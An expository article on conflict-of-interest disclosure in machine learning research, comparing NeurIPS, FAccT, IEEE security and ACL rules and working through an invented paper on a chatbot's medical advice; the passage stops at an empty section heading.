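# Conflict-of-interest disclosure in machine learning research: the rules of conferences, universities and medicine

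## What a conflict of interest is and what disclosure is meant to do

Conflict-of-interest disclosure means telling others about outside ties, usually financial, that could affect a researcher's judgment. In American biomedicine, a federal regulation requires universities to review the outside financial interests of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Machine learning took up the practice later. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, introduced a statement of funding and competing interests in 2020. Many people who study AI systems receive funding, computing power or a salary from the companies that sell them, so they often have to decide what to declare and to whom.

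### A risk in the situation

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a survey of papers on the computer processing of human language, takes its definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they also have an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment" in that relationship. An interest is any feature of the situation that tends to make the person's judgment "less reliable than it would normally be". Money, affection and loyalty all qualify.

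A judge who hears her brother's lawsuit has a conflict of interest even if she decides it fairly. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on American medicine, describes a conflict as the risk that a secondary interest, such as income or promotion, will outweigh a primary interest, such as sound research. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is therefore a judgment about their situation, not their conduct or character.

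Researchers often still take offence and reply that money would never sway them. The National Academies responds that outsiders cannot check this. A study involves hundreds of small decisions, and an inquiry into the motives behind them would be slow, intrusive and probably inconclusive. Researchers who sincerely believe they are unaffected may also be wrong, since social science research suggests that even small gifts can influence people without their noticing. Many readers cannot judge the work for themselves, and those who can may get to it only after the damage has happened. This weakens a better objection to disclosure, that readers should judge the work and leave the author's finances alone. Many research decisions are also close calls, and readers have to trust that the author made them for scientific reasons.

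If a secondary interest does distort a result, that is a different problem, perhaps scientific misconduct, and calls for other procedures. *Conflict of interest*, an online research ethics guide from the Embassy of Good Science, likewise says that conflicts are not themselves breaches of research integrity, though they make breaches more likely, and that they lead to unintended bias more often than to deliberate wrongdoing. The guide also describes intellectual conflicts, in which a researcher becomes so attached to a theory that he or she overlooks contrary evidence. Rules mostly cover financial conflicts instead. The National Academies defend this focus on the ground that money is easier to count and therefore easier to regulate fairly. They do not argue that money corrupts more than ambition does.

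Taken literally, the definition covers much of AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg counted every paper with at least one company-affiliated author as having a conflict, and found 16,226 among 58,687 papers on language processing from 2000 to 2024, or 27.65%. In 2024 the share was above one in three. Only 1,574 papers came from company authors alone, so most papers with a company author were collaborations. The count is crude, as Bosten and Kleinberg more or less concede when they call their reading of the definition strict. It includes papers by company employees on subjects in which their employer has no visible stake, and it misses professors with no company affiliation who hold shares or run their experiments on donated machines.

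### Reviewers, readers and employers

Three procedures in computing go by the name "conflict of interest", and a researcher can comply fully with one while disclosing nothing under the other two. In an invented case, Hanna Weiss has a post at a university, and a cloud-computing company has donated credits that her research group uses to rent processors. She also works one day a week for an AI company, and she has just written a paper on how often that company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

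When Weiss submits the paper to a conference, she has to declare reviewing conflicts, which are ties between an author and a reviewer that bar the reviewer from judging the paper. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, collects these ties for its 2026 meeting through profiles on OpenReview, its submission website. Weiss lists her employers for at least the last three years, and the system hides her paper from any reviewer or supervising "area chair" who has listed the same institution. She also enters relatives, her doctoral supervisor or students, and recent collaborators. These definitions don't cover money itself, so they leave out the donated credits and would allow a reviewer who owned shares in the chatbot's maker to be assigned her paper. ICML's stated penalty, rejection of all an author's papers, applies to authors who declare false conflicts to influence who reviews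 them.

Financial disclosures to readers belong in the published paper. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the fullest current forms of disclosure. Its checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, applies to studies that use or examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The item on competing interests covers research funding, joint projects, free computing or model access, present and past affiliations, shares, and relatives who work for a company with a financial interest in such models. Authors are to report all of these even if they think the tie made no difference, so Weiss would name both companies.

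*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides an example of a completed disclosure. One author works for NatWest Group, a British bank, but according to the disclosure he did the research in a personal capacity and the bank had no role in it. The other author's grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for about $70 of model access, and no AI company contributed anything. This is more useful than a list of names because readers learn who paid and what role the employer had.

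Weiss's university wants a report for a different purpose. MIT's policy on research conflicts (2025) requires researchers to disclose certain financial interests so that the institute itself can decide whether a conflict, or the appearance of one, exists, and it advises, "When in doubt-disclose." The official who decides needs details that are seldom published. *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, the next chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, lists them as the nature, scope, duration and monetary value of the relationship. Weiss would report her pay, and probably her hours, because at many universities the same officials also watch for conflicts of commitment, in which outside work takes time from the main job.

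| Weiss's tie | Conference reviewing system | Published paper | Report to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post | Employer | Printed affiliation | Already known |
| Donated cloud credits | No entry | Donor's name, as support in kind | Depends on the rules, since the credits go to her group and not to her |
| Part-time job | Employer | Company's name, as an affiliation | Pay, duties, duration, hours |
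| What follows | Colleagues at either employer do not review the paper | Readers decide how far to trust it | An official decides whether a conflict exists and what to do |

### The kinds of tie

The most familiar tie is a research grant, in which a company pays for a project, often one with agreed aims. A gift to a laboratory comes with fewer formal conditions. Computing credits and free model access involve no cash, but a study may be impossible without them. Salaries and consulting fees go to the researcher personally, and the National Academies consider such payments more worrying than money that passes through an institution under its supervision. Shares can rise or fall in value depending on the finding. Paid travel, meals and speaking fees are among the smaller ties. Duration matters as well as value, so a seat on an advisory board for several years is a closer tie than a single fee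 for a talk.

Credits and access deserve particular attention in AI. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorted the support behind them into monetary grants and gifts, credits from cloud and model vendors, and infrastructure such as donated hardware or supercomputer time. Industry credits were associated with less use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and hardware or supercomputer time with more. This does not show that the support caused the difference, because researchers who already preferred a closed commercial model may have applied for credits to pay for it. Still, it is a reason to record the form of support as well as its source. They also found no funding section or acknowledgement in 44% of the papers, so readers cannot tell whether that work was unfunded or the researchers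 did not mention their funding.

Authors disagree on whether free access counts as a competing interest. *GUIDE-LLM* says that it does. *After the Award* (2026), a study of the programmes that give academics access to the most advanced models, reports that its author has access through one of those programmes, states that the provider had no role in the work, and declares no competing financial interest. An attentive reader would learn of the access, but software that searched only for declared interests would count the paper as having none. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) came across several papers that acknowledged industry funding and then declared no competing interests. They do not suspect concealment, and guess that researchers regard such ties as irrelevant to their own choices.

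The amounts are even harder to find out. Feuerriegel and colleagues put their draft checklist to a panel of experts and kept only the items that more than two-thirds voted to include. The item on competing interests passed, but the item on computing resources, which covers the cost of a study, fell short and became optional. A reader may therefore learn that a company supplied free access but not whether it was worth $70 or $700,000.

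### How disclosure should work

For a disclosure to do any good, the researcher has to report the tie, someone who relies on the research has to see the report, and that person has to adjust their trust by the right amount. The researcher may also behave differently from the start, knowing that others will look.

The first step depends on authors recognising their own ties, which the cases above show they do not always do. The second depends on where the statement appears and who can read it. University officials read disclosure reports as part of their job, but readers of a paper have to look for the statement themselves.

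The third step is the hardest, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe declarations as a means for readers to "appropriately reduce trust", and it is difficult to know how much reduction is appropriate. Suppose, with invented figures, that independent teams call a product safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is dangerous, while teams with a tie to its maker do so 95% and 50% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds should be 82% confident of safety after a favourable paper from an independent team, but only 66% confident after one from a tied team. After an unfavourable paper, the reader should be 91% confident of danger if the team is tied and 89% if it is independent. The right adjustment therefore depends on the direction of the finding and on error rates that no ordinary disclosure contains. The National Academies cite critics who fear that readers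 will instead dismiss the work because of its author's biography.

The fourth step, deterrence, does not require such a calculation. The publisher of *Nature* urged authors to avoid undeclared interests that would embarrass them if they came out later, and a researcher who takes that advice may turn down the consulting fee altogether. The National Academies warn that researchers may also turn down collaborations that would have served the public and had adequate safeguards.

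### Stronger measures

The National Academies call disclosure "essential but insufficient". In their model, an institution obtains the disclosure, decides whether a conflict exists, and then asks whether the researcher must give up the tie or the work. It draws up a plan to manage the conflict only if neither is necessary, then monitors the plan and responds if the researcher departs from it. The report's committee observed that, in practice, institutions tend to treat eliminating the conflict as a last resort.

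Management leaves the tie in place but limits its influence, for instance by giving the data analysis to a colleague with no stake in the company. Recusal takes the person out of a particular decision or study. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), staff with a financial interest in an AI company take no part in Apollo's evaluations of that company. Prohibition bars anyone with a certain interest from a certain role. The Embassy of Good Science gives the example of barring a drug company's employees from leading clinical trials of its drugs. A researcher can sometimes escape a prohibition by selling the shares that create the conflict, which is called divestiture.

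An evaluator with independent funding can avoid taking payment from the companies it assesses. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies it assesses, which it discloses. Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market price, but refuses any fee that depends on the result and any separate grant or investment from them. Each arrangement rules out some of the worst ties, but both organizations still depend on the companies, Apollo for business and METR for access.

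How strict the response should be depends on how severe the conflict is. The National Academies judge severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Conflicts in research on a product's safety rate high on both. An unfavourable result can lead to regulation that cuts into a company's profits, and the researcher has wide discretion over what to measure and what to count as a harm. A false assurance of safety can affect everyone who uses the product.

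Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media. Researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, accepted a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to users' well-being. Meta and academics later worked together on a study of possible harms to the 2020 US election, and corrected their results for the number of comparisons they made. One result was a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The correction raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect, though the result would have been significant under the threshold from the well-being study. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the researchers may all have acted in good faith. But the two defensible choices lead to different conclusions about the same result, and because Meta controls the data, outsiders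 have little chance of checking what other choices would have shown.

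## The NeurIPS funding and competing-interests statement

Until 2020, NeurIPS authors could publish a paper without telling readers who had paid for it or who else was paying them. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, measured how often authors volunteered this information. They analysed the 10,772 papers whose text they could search from the 2015 to 2019 meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference. A script classified each paper as academic, industrial or mixed, based on the universities and companies named at the top. The mixed share grew by about 3.6 percentage points a year, while the purely academic share fell by 2.9.

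They then searched the acknowledgements of the purely academic papers for company names. Between 15% and 20% of the papers contained one, with no clear trend over the five years. But a search for the phrase "conflict of interest" and the word "disclosure" found an explicit conflict statement in only three of more than ten thousand papers.

The two searches measured different things. An author who thanks Google for a grant has disclosed the grant, even if the words "conflict of interest" don't appear. Some companies may have been named in the acknowledgements only because they employed a colleague who helped, and the second search could have missed sections headed "competing interests". Still, very few authors seem to have declared ties other than the paper's funding, such as consulting. Hagendorff and Meding also point out that they could not detect researchers who worked for both a university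 and a company but listed only the university.

### Two requirements, introduced together

NeurIPS announced its disclosure rule in February 2020, alongside a more famous rule on broader impact. Item 5 of its *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. Item 6 required authors to disclose funding and competing interests. The organisers explained the impact statement at some length. They wanted a "balanced perspective" and urged researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" (quoted in Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021). About the disclosures, they said only that such ties "could result in conflicts of interest". VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, suggested that the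 disclosures might reveal the role of big technology companies in the field.

The impact statement also drew most of the reaction. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto told his colleagues that the statement would trivialise important issues, and proposed that the conference's corporate sponsors write about their own impact on society. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute called the new rules a step in the right direction, because companies turn research into products so quickly. In VentureBeat's report, neither commented on financial disclosure.

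NeurIPS's 2020 guidance for authors required the impact section at submission, so that reviewers could check whether it was adequate, but required the funding disclosure only in the camera-ready version, the final text that authors submit after acceptance. Reviewers could also flag a paper on ethical grounds. According to Prunkl and colleagues, ethics advisers assessed 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

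The separate impact section lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced it with a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine.

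In 2021, authors could leave the checklist out of the published paper. NeurIPS now shows the answers to reviewers, publishes them with the paper, and rejects without review any submission that lacks them. The 2026 template has 16 questions, none of them about funding or competing interests. Question 8 covers how much computing the experiments needed, but not who paid for it.

### What authors have to declare

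The disclosure rule has hardly changed. The first part of NeurIPS's current *Funding Transparency Statement* covers support for the paper itself. Authors list every third party that supported "any aspect of the submitted work" in the 36 months before submission. NeurIPS names staff, data collection and labelling, computing hardware, cloud computing and programming help, so donated processors count as well as grants. Free access to a commercial model is not on the list, but the list is explicitly incomplete, and access to the model under test is plainly an aspect of the work. The term "third-party" is less clear. If all the authors work for one company and ran their experiments on its machines, the company is not obviously a third party, and they may conclude that they have nothing to list.

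The second part covers financial relationships outside the work. Authors must declare a relationship if others could perceive it as an influence on what they wrote, even if they do not feel influenced themselves. The other party need only be "broadly relevant to the work". The examples include sabbaticals, part-time jobs, lecture fees, advisory board seats, travel support, hardware and cloud services. Donated processors count as funding if a laboratory used them for the paper's experiments, and as a competing interest if a relevant company provided them for another project.

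NeurIPS sets no minimum amount, so even a $200 lecture fee counts, whereas the NIH regulation sets a monetary threshold for most interests. But NeurIPS does not ask authors to state the amount, so the fee and a $200,000 salary can look much the same in print. It also does not ask which author has the tie. Its sample statement includes "Part time employment with Company Z" without naming the author.

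The statement covers the 36 months before submission. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a deadline of May 6, so the window opened in May 2023. A consultancy that ended in April 2023 falls outside it, however much it paid. A job accepted after submission also falls outside it, even though authors did not learn the conference's decision until September 24 and finished their papers after that. An offer accepted before the deadline probably counts, since NeurIPS asks for revenue "promised to be paid" as well as revenue already received.

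Authors need not declare an organisation listed as their primary affiliation. This is sensible, because readers can see the employer's name under the author's. A professor who lists a company job as a second affiliation should still declare it. It is less clear whether employees must declare shares in their employer. Shares are a financial relationship, but NeurIPS then asks for "sources of revenue", and none of its examples mentions shares. An employee could easily read the exemption as covering everything from the employer.

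The 2020 version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* had no such exemption, so, read literally, it required a Google employee to declare Google. It also required authors to disclose "interactions" with relevant entities, where the current text has "financial relationships". NeurIPS may have changed the wording just to remove an inconsistency, rather than to narrow the rule, since the 2020 clause already began with a question about financial relationships. The current version also adds data processing and labelling to the kinds of support. Both versions have the same window and sample statement, and neither sets a minimum.

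NeurIPS still requires the statement, but the rule is less prominent than it was. The 2020 call for papers listed it among the year's significant changes, while the 2026 call does not mention it and refers authors to a handbook. Under that handbook, the camera-ready paper "must include a funding statement and competing interests disclosures". The source file of the 2026 paper template also has a note in the acknowledgements section that authors are "required to declare" both.

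### A statement for an invented paper

Suppose that Hanna Weiss, the professor in the earlier example, submitted her paper on dangerous medical advice to NeurIPS 2026 with three co-authors. Marlowe AI makes the chatbot and employs Weiss one day a week. Tern Cloud donated the computing credits. Daniel Osei is her doctoral student, Priya Raman works full-time for Marlowe AI, and Tomás Vidal works for a non-profit. Following the format of NeurIPS's sample, they could write:

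> Funding in direct support of this work: cloud computing credits donated by Tern Cloud; doctoral scholarship from the Alder Foundation; free model access from Marlowe AI.
>
> Additional revenues related to this work: part-time employment with Marlowe AI; honorarium for a lecture at Kestrel AI.

| Tie | Declared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tern Cloud's credits, worth $80,000 | Yes, without the value | Cloud computing used for the work |
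| Osei's scholarship | Yes | Stipend that supported the work |
| Free access to the chatbot | Yes | Support for an aspect of the work |
| Weiss's job at Marlowe AI | Yes, without her name or pay | The university is her primary affiliation |
| Vidal's $200 lecture fee from Kestrel AI, a competitor | Yes, without the amount | No minimum |
| Raman's salary from Marlowe AI | No | Primary affiliation |
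| Raman's shares in Marlowe AI | Unclear | Financial relationship, but perhaps not "revenue" |
| Osei's internship at Marlowe AI in summer 2022 | No | Ended before the window opened |
| Osei's job offer from Marlowe AI in July 2026 | No | Came after submission |
| Salary of Vidal's wife, who works for Kestrel AI | No | Authors declare only their own relationships |
| Marlowe AI's right to read the draft before submission | No | NeurIPS does not ask what a sponsor did |

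The statement follows the sample but could still mislead. Readers who see Raman's affiliation may assume that the part-time job at Marlowe AI is hers, and that Weiss, who designed the tests, is independent. Putting the relevant author's initials after each tie would prevent this. The authors could also add a sponsor-role statement disclosing whether Marlowe AI had asked for changes to the draft. NeurIPS requires neither the initials nor the sponsor-role statement. Most readers would surely rather know about Osei's new job than about Vidal's lecture fee.

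### What reviewers see

Reviewers do not see the funding and competing-interests disclosures, because the template automatically hides the acknowledgements, which contain them, in the anonymous submission. NeurIPS also tells authors to leave acknowledgements out at that stage and rejects papers that break its anonymity rules, so naming funders in the submission risks rejection.

The statement appears only after reviewers have finished their work. NeurIPS said in 2020 that this preserves double-blind reviewing, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. A grant number or a donor's name can easily reveal which laboratory wrote a paper. But reviewers are the people best placed to ask for a harder test or another comparison before publication. Weiss's reviewers would not know that the chatbot's maker employed two of the paper's authors, so they would have no special reason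 to question her definition of dangerous advice.

A conference can let some people read the disclosures while keeping authors anonymous to reviewers. In 2020 the NeurIPS program chairs, who run the review process, could see authors' names, so they could have read the disclosures without revealing the authors to reviewers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* provides for roughly this. Authors declare financial conflicts at submission, and the program chairs and an integrity chair can see them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), RAND, an American research organisation, gave reviewers the authors' full disclosure and asked them whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' interests. A conference could give reviewers part of the disclosure, such as that an author has a paid role at the company under study, without naming the author.

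The requirement applies only to the camera-ready version, but authors may post a preprint (a public draft) before or during review. Weiss could have posted her paper in May, and journalists and officials could have relied on it for months before any statement appeared.

### Checks and penalties

Under NeurIPS's handbook, no one has the job of checking the statement. The review form covers quality, clarity, significance, originality, limitations and ethical concerns, but not funding. Area chairs' listed duties end when they recommend a decision, before the authors have written the statement. Staff who process the final files might notice that the statement was missing, but could not tell whether it was complete.

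The handbook also specifies no penalty for a missing or false statement, whereas the penalties for collusion with reviewers and for plagiarism include rejection of all the offender's papers and a report to their institution. NeurIPS's Code of Ethics, under which the conference can reject a paper, does not mention funding or competing interests. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct* prohibits scientific misconduct "including fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". That wording allows for other offences, but does not mention missing or false statements.

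The best basis for a penalty is probably NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), which defines misrepresentation as a false statement of fact in a submission. This definition seems to cover an author who took consulting fees from a relevant company and then declared no competing interests, but it might not cover one who merely left out a tie. Most of the policy deals with collusion, and it sets no specific sanction for misrepresentation. If the program chairs found a violation, they would recommend a sanction to the board, which could choose anything from a warning to a permanent ban, subject to appeal. NeurIPS could therefore probably punish a false declaration that someone reported, but it has not told authors that it would.

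NeurIPS is firmer about conflicts of interest in reviewing, which it has always kept separate from the funding and competing-interests statement. Its 2020 rules on reviewing conflicts already covered recent employers and collaborators. NeurIPS now requires authors to list every affiliation of the last three years in their OpenReview profiles, including sabbaticals and consulting for one day a week, and warns that an outdated profile can lead to rejection. An author who omits a consultancy from the profile therefore risks rejection, but NeurIPS states no penalty for omitting it from the paper. This part of the profile is public, so readers can compare it with the paper, although the comparison would not reveal grants, lecture fees or shares.

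### Compliance

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many NeurIPS papers carry the statement, or how many of those statements are complete. The nearest evidence concerns other disclosures. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks such as labelling images. In 2020, 4 of 34 papers (12%) disclosed the workers' pay. In 2021, when the new checklist included questions about pay and ethics board approval, 26 of 48 (54%) disclosed pay, but the share that disclosed whether they had ethics board approval rose only from 18% to 19%.

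The samples are small, and payments to workers are probably less awkward to disclose than payments from a company. Still, a direct question seems to have helped with one of the two items, and nearly half the papers omitted payment even though reviewers could see the checklist. The checklist has no question about funding, and no reviewer reads what authors disclose about it.

A count would also be hard to interpret. Trišović and Sivaloganathan, who studied a much broader set of papers, had to group unfunded papers with those whose acknowledgements their software could not read and those whose funders they could not classify. NeurIPS also offers no standard sentence for authors with nothing to declare, so a blank could mean that they had no ties or that they forgot the rule. Researchers could learn more by comparing a sample of statements with the authors' public OpenReview profiles, which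 would at least reveal undeclared jobs and consultancies.

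## Rules at other computing conferences

NeurIPS asks authors to name who supported their work, but not to say what those supporters did. In 2023, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which publishes research on the social effects of computing, began to require both, but it has since made the whole disclosure optional. Two security conferences still require authors to disclose their financial interests to readers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, collects information about conflicts of interest but keeps it confidential.

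### What FAccT asked about sponsors

An audit that FAccT published in 2021 shows why a sponsor's conduct matters. Pymetrics sells software that scores job applicants by how closely their test results resemble those of an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University found that the software met an American guideline on employment discrimination, under which the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) point out in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that Pymetrics had funded the audit and set its criteria, and that four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

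The published paper disclosed all this. Young and colleagues accept that its authors were open, but doubt that they would have submitted it if the software had failed. They offer no direct evidence for this doubt, and a list of funders could not settle the question. A reader would need to know whether Pymetrics had a say in the decision to publish. According to the passage that Young and colleagues quote from the audit, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the methods or results. The passage does not cover the decision to publish.

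Young and colleagues also object that Pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited", and link this to the paper's acceptance. The company post they cite is dated May 2020, before the 2021 conference, so it supports the claim that Pymetrics advertised the audit better than the claim that it exploited FAccT's approval.

FAccT tightened its rules in two steps. In 2022 ACM FAccT required authors to acknowledge any funding that directly supported the research, and encouraged them to provide a longer disclosure, which would become compulsory a year later. Under the 2023 rule, ACM FAccT required authors to list their sources of support, including donated data and processing capacity, and their financial interests in anyone whom the paper might affect. They also had to write a sponsor-role statement, covering what each funder, sponsor or employer did in at least five parts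 of the work:

- designing and conducting the study
- obtaining and collecting the data
- analysing and interpreting the data
- preparing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it for publication

If a sponsor had no role in one of these, the authors had to state that too. This makes concealment harder to excuse. With an ordinary funding line, an author can leave out a sponsor's involvement and say that nobody asked. Under this rule, the author would have to deny that involvement in writing, and the denial could turn out to be false.

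Authors did not have to list their own employer as a source of support, since readers could see the affiliation, but they did have to describe its role if anyone there other than the authors had taken part. In one of FAccT's sample statements, the authors work for an invented company, NewCo, and have no outside funding, so a list of funders would be empty. NewCo's legal department, however, helped review and approve the manuscript and decide to submit it.

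Such approval can mislead readers even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers carry out ten sound audits of its products, seven of them favourable, and the lawyers release only those seven. Readers would see no failures. A sponsor-role statement would not reveal the three missing audits, but readers would at least know from it that the company could withhold results.

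The financial part of FAccT's 2023 disclosure covered the same 36 months as the NeurIPS statement but listed more kinds of ties, including patents, royalties and relevant non-financial interests. FAccT's samples also name the author who has a consultancy, while the NeurIPS sample does not. Neither conference asked for amounts.

The role statement had its own weaknesses. Authors did not have to specify what "review" meant, so it might mean that a company checked for trade secrets or that it rewrote the conclusions. The format was also easy to get wrong. In one sentence of another FAccT sample, NewCo participates in the preparation and review of the manuscript, but in the next it has no role in either.

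A paper with three sponsors required fifteen answers, and its authors might not have known all of them. Young and colleagues note that laboratories and departments often pool their funding, so students in particular may not know who pays for their work. They wanted the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind FAccT, to build a public funding record from reports that laboratories, departments and institutions would submit over many years. This would reduce the burden on individual authors but would not show who approved a particular manuscript.

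FAccT soon dropped the requirement. The 2024 call for papers from ACM FAccT encouraged statements on ethics, adverse impacts and the authors' backgrounds, but did not mention funding. The guide that ACM FAccT (2025) issued the following year listed a competing-interests section among those that authors "may include". The guide for the 2027 conference, which ACM FAccT (2026) updated in August, keeps the section optional. It suggests that authors mention their funding, dual affiliations and other outside interests, but does not specify what period to cover or call for a description of what sponsors did.

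The only closing statement that guide requires from every author concerns the use of generative AI in writing the paper, and authors who omit it risk rejection without review. Authors must therefore report that a chatbot corrected the grammar, even though they need not report that a company approved the manuscript. The guides give no reason why the funding rule lapsed. One reason may have been the work of completing the statements, or the organisers may have accidentally left the rule out when they rewrote their instructions.

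### Security conferences

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, still requires financial disclosure. Under its call for the 2027 meeting, authors must include in the camera-ready version "any financial interest related to the research described", as well as the usual acknowledgement of funding. Its examples are an author who sits on the advisory board of a cryptocurrency foundation and a professor who is chief technology officer of a company that analyses malware. The symposium also requires members of its program committee, who review the papers, to declare their competing interests, whereas NeurIPS's statement covers only authors.

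In its 2024 policy, which shares some wording with a version in place by 2022, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors to disclose research support from any organisation that could gain or lose financially from the publication. It also asks for any specific role the funder had in the design, data collection, analysis, manuscript or decision to publish. Personal interests include shares, consulting fees, travel reimbursements and patents. Employment counts if it is current, anticipated, or recent enough to overlap with the project.

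The policy sets no minimum amount. It notes that many American universities require faculty to disclose interests above $10,000 or 5% of a company's equity, but it calls any such figure arbitrary. Its guideline is that authors should declare whatever "could embarrass you" if it became public after the work appeared. This guideline catches small ties that look bad, but an author who sincerely believes a tie is irrelevant won't expect it to cause embarrassment and is therefore likely to leave it out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspected similar reasoning behind the missing declarations they found.

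The symposium's rules are clear in two cases where those of NeurIPS are not. Authors need not declare holdings in diversified funds, or shares in their own company if they publish under its name and hold no executive or leadership position there. In the invented chatbot paper from the previous section, Priya Raman could therefore omit her shares in Marlowe AI unless she held such a position. Readers would know from her affiliation that she had a stake in the result but not how large it was, and an early employee of a successful start-up may own shares worth many years' salary.

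Daniel Osei, the doctoral student, accepted a job at Marlowe AI after submitting the paper, so the job falls outside the NeurIPS disclosure window. The security symposium asks about anticipated employment and collects disclosures after a paper is accepted, so he would have to declare the job there. The symposium's rule is better because an author who is negotiating with a company has at least as much reason to please it as one who gave a lecture there two years earlier.

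Other conferences can copy such a policy with little effort. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* for 2027 adapts the symposium's text, with one useful change. It separates an organisation's role in the research from its financial support, so authors must disclose a company that helped with the analysis even if it paid nothing. In one of its examples, an author did the work as an intern at a company that helped to collect and analyse the data and "approved this manuscript prior to publication". The policy requires the sort of information FAccT required in 2023, but authors don't have to go through every stage and record that a sponsor did nothing.

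Enforcement is as uneven as at NeurIPS. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can immediately reject a paper whose authors give incorrect or incomplete information about their reviewing conflicts. It sets no specific penalty for an incomplete financial disclosure, although the chairs reserve the power to take measures that the call does not list.

### Confidential disclosure at ACL

In February 2025 Bosten and Kleinberg criticised ACL because its code of ethics did not require a conflict-of-interest statement. They found it ironic that authors must declare their interests in academic journals but not at ACL's conferences. They proposed a short statement or a checkbox at submission, with a description of the conflict.

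ACL's publication ethics policy, a version of which was in place by June 2024, requires authors, reviewers and editors to "confidentially disclose" every affiliation and relationship that might constitute a conflict of interest when they submit a paper. That is broad enough to include a consultancy or a large shareholding. Review and publication then follow ACL's existing conflict-of-interest policy for conferences. At ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, authors list any conflicts in their OpenReview profiles.

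The clause therefore provides the mandatory disclosure that Bosten and Kleinberg wanted, but not the transparency, because it does not require authors to put anything in the published paper. An organiser could use a confidential report to keep a colleague from reviewing the work, but the report would not help a reader decide whether to trust a favourable evaluation. The ACL committee that wrote the policy also handles cases that others refer to it, though somebody would first have to discover the undisclosed tie.

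### Company authors in language research

Bosten and Kleinberg base their criticism on the largest count of company authors in ACL's own publications. They downloaded 66,924 papers from the association's online archive and removed conversion errors, whole volumes of proceedings and papers with missing or unreadable affiliations. They then searched the remaining affiliations for corporate abbreviations such as "GmbH" and company names such as Meta and OpenAI. From 2000 to 2024, 27.65% of papers had a company author. The yearly share stayed below 25% between 2002 and 2018, then rose above that level and peaked at 36% in 2022.

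The share of papers with a company author varied widely by venue. It was 35% at EMNLP (a large conference on empirical methods), 32% at the main ACL conference, 23% in the journal *Computational Linguistics* and 18% at workshops. With so many papers, chance is very unlikely to explain the differences (χ² = 1232.5, with 13 degrees of freedom), but the test does not identify the cause. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that companies may produce work that suits the large conferences, or may prefer to publish there.

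They give the company share as 30% at the North American chapter's conference, 24% at the European one and 30% at the Asia-Pacific one. They say the North American share is higher than the other two, but their figures support this only for Europe.

Counting papers can make companies look more dominant than counting researchers would. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of 22 million articles across many disciplines, in which 3.7% of authors with a single affiliation worked for a company. That figure is not directly comparable with 27.65%, which is a share of papers rather than authors. If 3.7% of authors worked for companies and were scattered at random among papers with five authors each, about 17% of the papers would have at least one company author. Larger teams would raise that percentage even if companies employed the same share of the field's researchers. Larger teams could therefore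 explain some of the growth after 2018, although the figures do not show how much.

A more serious weakness is that affiliation is a poor stand-in for conflict of interest. The count is also a poor guide to what disclosure rules could add, because every tie in it was already visible at the top of the paper and readers would learn nothing from seeing it repeated. A competing-interests statement is useful mainly for ties left out of the count, such as consulting by professors. For papers by company employees, readers would learn more from a sponsor-role statement, since they already know the employer but not whether it could block publication.

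### Rules about reviewing only

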